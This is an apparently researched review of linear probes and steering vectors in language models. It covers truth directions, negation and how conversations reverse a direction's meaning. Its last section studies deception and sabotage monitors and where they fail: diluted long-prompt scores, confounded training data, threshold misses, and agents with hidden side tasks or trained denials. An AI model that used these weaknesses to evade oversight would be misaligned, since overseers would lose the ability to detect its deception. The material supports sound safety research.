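As a control, Marks shuffled the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the general statistics of the weights. A linear probe could still detect the name and the "not", but it detected their XOR no better than the 75% baseline for features that only add. The baseline is 75% because a probe that detects "Alice", "not" or both already agrees with XOR in three of the four cases. Random non-linear processing alone therefore doesn't explain the result.

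If XOR directions were as long as the feature directions, every probe trained in one context would perform at chance in the opposite one (the t = 1 row of the table). But a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, while one trained on statements without "not" transferred poorly to negated ones. Marks found this puzzling because the interactions seemed to be everywhere but only sometimes hurt transfer.

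Shah answered by pointing to salience, which is how much the activations vary along a direction. If the vector for *a* is twice as long as the interaction's, the probe's signal shrinks in the new context but keeps its sign. Marks's plots supported this. The "not" feature dominated the first principal component and the name dominated the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth.

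They disagreed more about why XORs would be present but only weakly represented. Shah suggested that XORs might be a side effect of other computations, or that the model might compute them because they are sometimes useful but devote less capacity to them. Marks objected that "true" XOR "banana" could never be useful, so the second explanation would require a model that computes XORs indiscriminately but not XORs of XORs, whose number grows exponentially.

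One reply to Marks described how a probe could read XOR even if the model never computes it separately. An attention head has a fixed amount of attention to distribute, so a head that fetches information about both A and B contributes less to each when both are present. A's vector therefore differs slightly when B is present, and a probe can detect the difference. This is the interaction term in its original sense, and it is probably the best explanation for faint XORs of unrelated features. In another reply's test on random networks, XOR became readable only if the input stored each feature many times over, as transformers often do.

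A third researcher tried to reproduce the finding in a different model, using the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews as the two features. Probes for each feature were over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%, the additive baseline. So Marks's result may not hold for all pairs of features or all models.

A toy model shows how readable XORs and probes that generalise can coexist. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer to compute "x and y" for every pair among 100 yes/no inputs, of which three were on at a time. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. After training, every neuron received every input, with a weight of either about 0.1 or about −0.25, rather than being assigned to particular pairs. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to their two weights. Because neurons output zero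 whenever their total input is negative, the groups respond differently to the four combinations of the two inputs, and a weighted sum of the groups' outputs can reproduce any truth table, including XOR.

But a probe needs larger weights to read XOR than to read a single input. In Newgas's example, the weight vector for XOR across the four groups is about 2.4 times as long. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the single input even when XOR would fit the training data equally well. This is Shah's salience argument in a case where we can calculate everything, although a one-layer network with unrelated inputs is far simpler than a language model.

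### Truth and negation

Negation is the best-studied case in which the interaction is large. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing truth probes failed on statements containing "not", as Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, recount. Marks and Tegmark then compared the direction separating true from false city statements with the corresponding direction for negated ones. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B the two directions were opposite, further on they were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they aligned. In the worked example the cosine between the two directions is

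(s² − t²)/(s² + t²)

which goes from −1 to 0 to 1 as the interaction shrinks from dominating to nothing.

Let a be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let b be +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Their interaction, ab, indicates whether the claim without "not" is true. It is +1 for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a feature could represent close association, as between Paris and France. A model could easily compute this before it processes the effect of "not". Association and negation could equally be treated as the basic concepts, with truth as their interaction. Either way, a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish truth from association.

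Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler turned this into a model of the activations in *Truth is Universal* (2024):

activation = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the mean for the statement's topic and polarity. The vector t_G is a general truth direction that works for both polarities, while the relation of t_P to truth flips with negation. This is the worked example with t_G = s·e1, t_P = t·e3 and the effect of b absorbed into μ. Researchers call t_P the "polarity direction", which is misleading because the vector that marks a sentence as negated is part of μ. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) separates all three directions in Llama-2 on city statements, finding perpendicular directions for truth, for the truth of the claim without "not", and for polarity.

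Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured these vectors in Qwen2.5-1.5B by writing each fact in true and false versions, both affirmative and negated. The truth direction from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. Its cosine with the direction from negated statements was −0.415. If the two vectors have equal length, the formula above implies that the interaction is about 1.6 times as long as the general truth vector, well past the point where a probe inverts. The general direction, estimated from both polarities, had an AUROC of 0.954 on negated statements in the same activations.

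The size of the interaction depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, while those from the middle layers did well. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for more than t_P.

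Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction model describes a passing stage of the computation, which fits their data well. Early probes capture whether the claim is true without "not". The paper's conclusion that they mainly capture polarity isn't quite right, because polarity never varies in a training set of affirmative statements and so can't help a probe there.

This also helps explain the results of *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, in eight Llama models. It counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models. Bao and colleagues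 therefore argue that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods were at fault.

But they used only one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equal at that layer in the instruction-tuned version, so the formula predicts mixed results across topics. The same model might well have passed on all six topics a few layers later. More capable models may still resolve negation more thoroughly, or at an earlier relative depth, but testing one layer per model can't distinguish between these possibilities.

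Later layers don't always solve the problem. In November 2026, Laubrock asked models whether statements were true and trained probes on the final activation before the answer, at two-thirds of the models' depth. Laubrock measured the probes' sensitivity with d′, which is 0 at chance and negative when a probe tends to score false statements above true ones. Probes trained on simple city statements had a d′ of −1.28 on negated ones in OLMo 2 7B and −1.43 in Apertus 1.5 8B (AUROC 0.18 and 0.16), both in their base versions, before any assistant training. Probes trained on negated statements ranked every pair of a true and a false statement correctly, so the activations did contain the information.

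After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the same procedure gave +0.69 for OLMo 2 and +3.05 for Apertus (AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.98). Fine-tuning had changed the relative size of truth and association. Poulis and colleagues found that the problem disappears by the middle layers, but all four models they studied were instruction-tuned, so this may not hold for base models. A probing method that passes a negation test on one version of a model may fail on another.

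A model can make the same error as the probe when asked directly. The base version of Apertus rated false negated statements as more likely to be true than true negated statements (d′ = −0.88). The base version of OLMo 2 weakly favored the true ones (d′ = +0.80), even though the transferred probe was wrong. Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements follow the association direction.

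### Training on both polarities

The standard fix is to include both polarities in the training data. If b is +1 in half of the examples on each side of the contrast, b and ab both average to zero within each class, and the difference-of-means direction is e1. In the worked example, the probe's accuracy is then 97.7% in both contexts. This is one percentage point lower than before in the original context, because the probe no longer benefits from the interaction.

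A difference of means improves little if only a few examples have b = +1. With 10% such examples, the direction for t = 0.5 is (1, 0, −0.4), and accuracy where b = +1 is 93%, compared with 91% without any. Logistic regression can make better use of a few examples because it gives extra weight to those it gets wrong, while a difference of means weights all examples in a class equally.

Methods based on principal components may fail even on balanced data. In the worked example, the true-minus-false differences are 2(s·e1 + t·e3) for one polarity and 2(s·e1 − t·e3) for the other. Their average points along e1, but if t is greater than s, their main axis is e3. Vicidomini extracted the main direction of such differences from a mixture of polarities, and that direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. Representation engineering also uses the main axis of difference vectors,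 so it could pick up association when its user wants truth.

Real probes generally benefit from mixed training. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated city statements improved transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes got better at negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. Training on both "larger than" and "smaller than" statements also beat training on "larger than" alone, even for test sets with a very different structure. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a truth direction for Qwen3-32B, fitted to statements about cities and Spanish translations, along with their negations. Its AUROC was 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately. It scored between 0.94 and 1.00 when applied without refitting to new statements in 15 fine-tuned models, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it typically identified only half of the true statements.

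A direction that reads truth better doesn't always have more effect on the model's verdict. Marks and Tegmark also added their directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations for false statements and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards the one it gives for true statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction from 77% to 85% of the full distance. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones lowered it from 71% to 26%, and Marks and Tegmark have no explanation for the drop.

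Mixed training also can't create a direction that the model lacks. If s is zero, the balanced difference of means is zero, and no single linear probe can work in both contexts. In early layers, where the model hasn't yet combined the fact with the "not", s is close to zero.

### Factors nobody varied

If the examples vary b, c and other factors independently of each other and of a, with both values equally common, every product such as ab, ac or abc averages out of the difference of means. The developer therefore doesn't have to balance the dataset separately against every XOR and other logical combination of features, which Marks worried nobody could do. The developer needs only a list of the basic factors, and random sampling can balance many of them at once.

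Only factors that vary in the data can be balanced, though. Interactions with all the other factors still enter the probe's weights, and these can add up even if each is tiny. Suppose a hundred factors are constant in training, and each has an interaction with a that is a tenth as long as a's own vector. With the same noise as before, the probe's accuracy is 99.8% in training but 92% in a new context where half of these factors have changed. A probe without the interactions would score 97.7% in both, but you couldn't tell from the training data that it was better.

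Several factors besides negation can affect a truth probe. Poulis and colleagues report that asking a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the geometry of its truth directions, and that truth becomes readable later for arithmetic than for simple facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements including some about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Standard probes often confidently labelled the statements about invented things as true or false, because the probes' training data contained no statements that were neither.

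Developers of deception monitors face the same difficulty, because they must train them on the examples of deception they can collect and can't know which features those examples share. The truth probes above also learned from isolated statements, so their training data didn't vary the earlier turns of a conversation.

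## How a conversation changes what a direction means

A chat model usually reads a statement after several turns of conversation, and these earlier turns are a second factor that can interact with truth. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the strength of this interaction, mainly in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B.

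### The margin score

The researchers collected yes/no questions, half with the true answer "yes" and half with "no". Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences), were about the topic of a particular conversation.

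For each question, they filled in "Yes" as the model's answer in one run and "No" in another, and recorded the activation at that word. This shows how the model represents both the true and the false answer, whichever it would have given itself. They then trained a linear probe by logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to tell true answers from false ones, and summarised its performance with a margin score:

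margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score in log-odds, a⁺ is the true answer to question q, a⁻ is the false answer, and the sum runs over all questions in a set. If the margin is negative, the probe scores false answers higher than true ones on average.

If the effects of truth and conversation are additive, a conversation shifts the scores of the true and false answers equally, so the margin between them doesn't change. Suppose that without a conversation, the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false answer scores −3, for a margin of 6. If they score −3 and −1 after a conversation, the margin is −2. The change of −8 is the interaction term between truth and conversation, measured along the probe's weights.

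*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that even irrelevant context can considerably shift a sentence's position along a truth direction. This shift is compatible with additivity if it is the same for true and false sentences.

### Opposite day

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained the probe without any conversation and then tested it on "opposite day", a children's game in which people say the opposite of what they mean. A user announced the game, and the model's scripted replies to two example questions were false (for instance, that all Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica). The announcement alone brought the scores of true and false answers much closer together. After the examples, false answers scored higher than true ones. A direction trained on ethical questions also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B as well.

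The likely reason is that the training data didn't separate the true answer from the answer the model was supposed to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied this problem in a game where a model should tell an ally the truth about a secret bit and lie to a rival. A truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when tested on rivals. A probe trained on both, with about twice as many examples, reached 1.000 on the same activations.

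Lampinen and colleagues used the same remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, so the probe had to find a direction that worked whether or not the model was supposed to answer truthfully. When choosing the layer, they also considered how well the probe performed on held-out generic questions in the conversations they were about to test.

### Conversations that reverse the refitted direction

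They then replayed two scripted conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and ends by calling itself a god.

In both cases, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The refitted probe scored false answers to these questions above true ones, even though opposite day no longer fooled it. The model's own answers changed in a similar pattern. Its accuracy was:

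| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The interaction is therefore between the truth of the answer, the conversation and the topic of the question. Flipping the probe's sign for the whole conversation would correct its output on the chakra questions but make it wrong on the generic ones. A developer who tested the probe in a long conversation with only general-knowledge questions would miss the problem.

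Lampinen and colleagues found a similar reversal when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, so the effect doesn't depend on the model reading someone else's words. It also appeared in every layer from the point where truth first becomes readable, about a third of the way through the model. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4-billion version showed little change, so larger models may be more susceptible. The team couldn't run this test on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation.

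The way a text presented its claims made a large difference. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, even though the model had supposedly written it at the user's request. A story about a language model with Gemma's name gaining consciousness changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model took each side.

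A change of role can also undo part of the reversal. After the chakras conversation, the team added a turn in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the scores for chakra questions substantially back towards the correct answers, but the margin stayed at or below chance.

Unexpectedly, the same turn lowered the margin for generic questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly. The probe's scores therefore don't always match the model's answers.

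The main weakness of these experiments is that they cover few conversations, because each conversation needs its own set of questions. The true answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is also open to dispute, which makes the chakras conversation the cleaner test.

### What the reversal could mean

The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* reports that moving a premise along the truth direction also moved related hypotheses. False claims early in a conversation might therefore carry over to later questions on the same topic, which would explain why generic questions were unaffected.

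Additivity could still hold after such a change. The model might use the same vector for "true" as before but attach it to the other answer. The conversation would then interact with the researchers' labels, which record what is true in the world, but not with the concept as the model represents it.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer the explanation that the direction follows the role the model is playing. The debate supports this explanation, because a lasting change in the model's knowledge would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. If they are right, concepts could still add, provided the relevant concept is "true according to the current character". The model might also keep its default view along another direction, which a different probe could read.

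Other experiments show that playing a role doesn't always reverse a truth direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers scored false claims that people of the time believed, such as that light travels through a luminiferous aether. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers raised these claims' scores by only 0.05. System prompts and examples in the prompt also had little effect.

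For comparison, they tested emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave broadly. This training raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28 and rotated the truth direction itself, leaving a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues put the answers in the model's. This difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they rescored the statements as the model's own. A long conversation in which the model has already committed itself to a view may have a stronger effect than a persona prompt.

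The remaining possibility is that the probe never measured truth alone. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that many truth and lie probes partly track whether an answer follows instructions. If the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, such probes tend to score the wrong answer "[11]" as more truthful than the correct answer "(13)". Truth and context might then add perfectly, and the probe would fail because its weights include something besides truth.

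To remove this confound, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions for which the system prompt required the false answer. On Gemma 3 27B, their probe separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.900 when both followed the same persona prompt, such as one for a flat-earther. So a fixed direction can still track the model's default view in short role-plays. This result may not extend to long conversations, because each persona was a short system prompt followed by a single question. The opposite-day questions in Lampinen and colleagues' refit also served much the same purpose, but they didn't prevent the reversal.

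These results suggest that the opposite-day reversal came from a poorly trained probe, while the later reversals more likely reflect the model's role. A probe trained inside the chakras conversation could test this. It would have to rank true answers above false ones for both generic and chakra questions, because a probe for chakra questions alone could succeed by reversing the old direction. If it also worked on new questions of both kinds, the model would still represent truth separately from its role. Lampinen and colleagues do not report such a probe.

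### The same steering vector before and after a conversation

Steering vectors may reverse too. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test this directly with the factuality direction, because they measured it after the answer was already in place. For steering, they trained a new direction to predict, at the token before the answer, whether the answer was "Yes". They trained it on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt.

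Without a conversation, adding this vector biased the model towards "Yes", as intended. After the chakras conversation, adding the same vector biased the model's answers to chakra questions towards "No". After the consciousness conversation, the vector still pushed answers to consciousness questions in roughly the intended direction. The paper plots these shifts but doesn't state their sizes.

The accuracy figures suggest an explanation. After the chakras conversation, the model got every chakra question wrong. Answering "Yes" to everything would have got half of them right, so the model was consistently reversing the truth. If the vector represents "this claim is true", a model playing a role that requires false answers might turn it into the answer "No", as it would on opposite day. After the consciousness conversation, accuracy was 36.4%, so the model wasn't consistently reversing the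 truth there.

On this explanation, the vector keeps its meaning, but later layers use it differently depending on the conversation. Steering the model during an opposite-day conversation would be a simple test. If the explanation is right, even a perfect truth direction could have opposite effects in different conversations.

### How averages hide reversed effects

Steering can also backfire on ordinary prompts without any conversation. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and personality traits. At steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the logit (raw output score) of the answer showing the behaviour minus that of the other answer, then fitted a line to these differences.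 The line's slope, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

For every behaviour, the slope varied widely between questions and was negative for some. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the questions. In some datasets, the slopes formed two separate clusters, so the average slope described few questions well.

Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 3 for 60% of inputs and lowers them by 2 for the other 40%. Its average effect is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = +1, the same as for a vector that raises the log-odds by 1 for every input. To distinguish the two vectors, we have to look at how the effects vary across inputs. Fitting a line to the average response can't distinguish them, because its slope is the average of the individual slopes.

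Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A, and others when it was labelled B. Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when constructing the vectors, so the average difference shouldn't favour either letter. But the model can still respond differently to the same vector depending on the answer format.

Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly remained so after changes to the system or user prompt, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem because people often steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do. Good performance on familiar prompts is weak evidence that a direction works generally because, as Tan and colleagues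 note, any continuous function looks linear over a small enough range.

Even the average effect of steering can have the wrong sign. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, contrastive activation addition steered the model away from the intended behaviour at most layers.

### Which geometry predicts reliable steering

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the training activations that a vector would work. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other prompts, using Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. About a third of test prompts moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

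Two measurements predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. One was the average cosine between the steering vector and each difference that went into it. If a behaviour always added the same vector, every difference would equal the steering vector and the cosine would be 1. If the differences have equal lengths and the average cosine is 0.5, the shared vector accounts for only a quarter of their squared length. The other was how far apart activations with and without the behaviour lay along the vector, relative to the spread within each group.

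*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found the same pattern in six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models on 38 datasets. The best predictor of steerability was the squared length of the steering vector divided by the variance within the two groups, with a correlation of 0.76. In artificial activations built as exact sums, this ratio closely tracked whether the difference of means matched the true concept vector, and was unrelated to the maximum overlap between concept vectors. However, the paper measured steerability as the slope of the average response, so these correlations don't show how many individual inputs moved the wrong way.

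Agreement between the differences can be low even without an interaction. In the standard set-up, the two prompts in a pair end in different answer letters, and the letter that matches the behaviour varies between questions. Each difference therefore includes a step from A to B or from B to A. These steps cancel in the average but lower the cosines between the differences, even if letter and behaviour add perfectly.

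Higher agreement doesn't guarantee better steering either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts and found that instructions or worked examples made the differences agree more. But none of the seven clearly steered better than the others, and each moved between 29% and 43% of test prompts the wrong way. Instructions may raise agreement only because they add the same text to every pair. Agreement can still help predict which behaviours are steerable, but a developer can't make a behaviour steerable just by rewriting the prompts to raise agreement.

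The activation before steering may give some warning that steering will fail on a particular prompt. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed prompts into types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation pointed partly against the steering vector. The paper concludes that the model doesn't encode the concept for those prompts. But a context that reversed the direction's meaning could also make the activation point against the vector, so this measurement can't distinguish between the two explanations.

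Braun's seven kinds of prompt also produced vectors for the same behaviour that had similar average effects, even though their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer whichever vector was used, with correlations often above 0.8. The correlations were much lower for which individual prompts responded, and negative for some pairs of vectors. Two vectors with similar average scores on a benchmark can thus fail on different users' requests.

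## What this does to deception and misbehaviour monitors

Developers who monitor a model through its activations apply one fixed readout to every conversation, whatever its topic, length or setting. They need a given score to mean the same thing in all of these conversations, because the alarm goes off at a single threshold.

### From a contrast to an alarm

The best-known linear probe for deception comes from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train it. A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then insert a simple factual statement as the model's reply. They train a logistic regression to predict from the activations which prompt the model received. Both prompts are paired with the same statements, so the probe can't rely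 on a statement's wording. Natarajan and colleagues also drop the last five tokens, so that the probe can't learn whether the statement is true. According to Jayabahu, the original probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on tests such as concealing insider trading.

The result doesn't carry over to every kind of deception. With the same prompts on Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. On questions where models lie under pressure about facts they know, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies. But when they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest of that dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. Some of these probes may have used quirks of their dataset, but most kinds of deception still seem to have a linear readout, though its direction differs from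 one kind to another.

Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choices of layer, statements and tokens together accounted for under 6%. The best single probe averaged 0.721, compared with 0.797 when the best probe was picked for each dataset after the fact. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is several concepts and that developers should match probes to the threats they care about. It's also possible that deception is one concept whose vector changes with the setting, but a monitor with one fixed direction would fail in either case.

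A probe scores single tokens, so the developer must also decide how to pool these scores over a whole text. The obvious choice is the mean:

score = (1/n) Σ w·hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings shaped the probes the company now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. They trained the probes on short prompts, because activations for long ones take up a lot of storage, and tested them on prompts that surrounded an attack request with up to a million tokens of code. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 14% of attack requests in short prompts and 99% in long ones.

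The failure comes from averaging over tokens. If 100 tokens carry the attack and each scores 10 points higher than usual, the mean rises by 1 in a prompt of 1,000 tokens and by 0.001 in a prompt of a million. The effect of harmful content on the score therefore depends on prompt length, even if the activations are exact sums.

Taking a maximum removes the dilution, but every extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. When Kramár and colleagues kept the linear probe but used the peak of a running average of its token scores, it missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average in each window of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised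 as stories. Passing the 8% of requests with the least certain probe scores to a language model gave fewer errors than using the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold that only a fixed share of harmless examples exceeds. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) used a probe to monitor an agent that read malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent had ten attempts at each case. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test cases. AUROC can be high despite these failures because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each of ten steps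 has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the truth probe trained only on allies ranked rival cases almost perfectly backwards, while the one trained on both roles made no errors. The main subject was a version of Gemma 2 9B that had learned from rewards to lie to rivals, and it did so in every test. Four other reward-trained models, from three model families in all, gave similar results. A developer who saw only the first probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The confusion arises in three steps:

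1. With allies, the true bit and the answer that the task calls for are always the same. A probe for the truth and a probe for the expected answer get identical training data, so they end up with identical weights.
2. By the final layer the model has prepared its answer. The activations vary strongly with that answer, and the probe's weights pick this up.
3. With rivals, the expected answer is the opposite of the truth. If the answer contributes more to the score than the truth does, the probe ranks the cases backwards.

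On rivals, the probe's AUROCs for the truth and for the expected answer must therefore sum to 1, so an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth means 0.994 for the expected answer.

The reversal reflects both an interaction and a confounded training set. Let a be the true bit and r the role, each coded as +1 or −1, with r = +1 for allies. The expected answer is then a·r. If the activations contained only a vector for the truth and a vector for the role, a probe trained on allies would rank rivals equally well, however confounded its training data. The reversal shows that the activations also have a component for a·r. We can call this component an interaction between truth and role, or we can count the answer as a third concept. If we count it as a third concept, the activations may be exact sums, and the only fault is that the training data never separated the truth from the answer.

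The answer component seems to be large. In four reward-trained models, the weights from ally-only and mixed training had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer. In the earlier worked example, these cosines would make the interaction about 1.4 to 1.6 times as long as the truth vector, and any ratio above 1 reverses the ranking. This is a rough estimate, because Jayabahu used logistic regression rather than differences of means.

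Testing on more allies can't reveal the problem. Jayabahu trained two probes on Llama 3.1 8B using different system prompts, and both were perfect on held-out allies under one of these prompts. On the same rival cases, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Mixed training may have succeeded because the probe reads a leftover copy of the prompt, which states the secret bit, rather than anything the model believes. In a variant where Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and perfect by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model learned from rewards to lie selectively in that variant.

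Mixed training also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have if the model has never been caught lying. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that a few positive examples can be enough if there are many negative ones. But one of its test tasks was spam detection, and the paper warns that unfamiliar kinds of misalignment could be much harder to detect.

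### A monitor that depends on an interaction

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues reported a more optimistic result in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled for whether the assistant's last reply contains a statement that the model believes to be false. In 76% of the transcripts, the last reply answers a follow-up question. For example, the assistant first answers honestly or deceptively, then replies "Yes" or "No" when the user asks whether that answer was accurate.

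The transcripts include all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer with a "Yes" or "No" reply, which prevents the kind of confusion that Jayabahu found. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, and the reverse holds for "No". Whether the reply is a lie is therefore the XOR of the first answer's honesty and the word in the reply. No linear probe could read this label if the model's representations of those two features only added. But single-layer linear probes on Qwen3.5-397B had an average AUROC of 0.925 on held-out transcripts. The model evidently compares the reply with what came before and represents the result along a separate direction.

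The scoring method depends on this comparison too. After each action by an agent, Hollinsworth and colleagues append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "No." in one run and "Yes." in another, and subtract the two scores. Anything in the context that raises both scores equally cancels out, which is useful because such effects make thresholds unreliable. The difference measures the interaction between the transcript and the reply. If their effects on the log-odds were additive, the difference would be the same for every transcript, and the monitor would detect nothing.

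They tested the probes on nine models acting as agents in SHADE-Arena, where some agents were told to carry out a hidden side task, such as an unauthorised payment. The three largest models also did system administration tasks in BashArena. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps in SHADE-Arena from the start of the side task onwards. In the two environments, it flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of these steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcripts. The difference in AUROC was far smaller, with the best probe reaching 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and the strongest text monitor 0.977.

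The comparison may make the probes look better than they are. The agents' system prompts described the side task. The text monitors didn't see those prompts, but the probes read activations that could carry the information. A model that decided on sabotage on its own would have no such prompt. The researchers also set each detector's threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure its false-positive rate, so these figures don't show how well the thresholds would work on new tasks.

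Another experiment tested whether the probes respond to context when they should. The team trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. It had no such goal with free-tier customers, so the same denial was true. The system prompts for the two groups differed by only one line. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones.

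The probe's ability to detect lies also depended on context. One model had learned to answer maths questions wrongly in English and to deny doing so. The probe separated its lies from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, which rose to 0.93 when the preceding turn contained an example of the behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such an example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal.

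### What linearity costs

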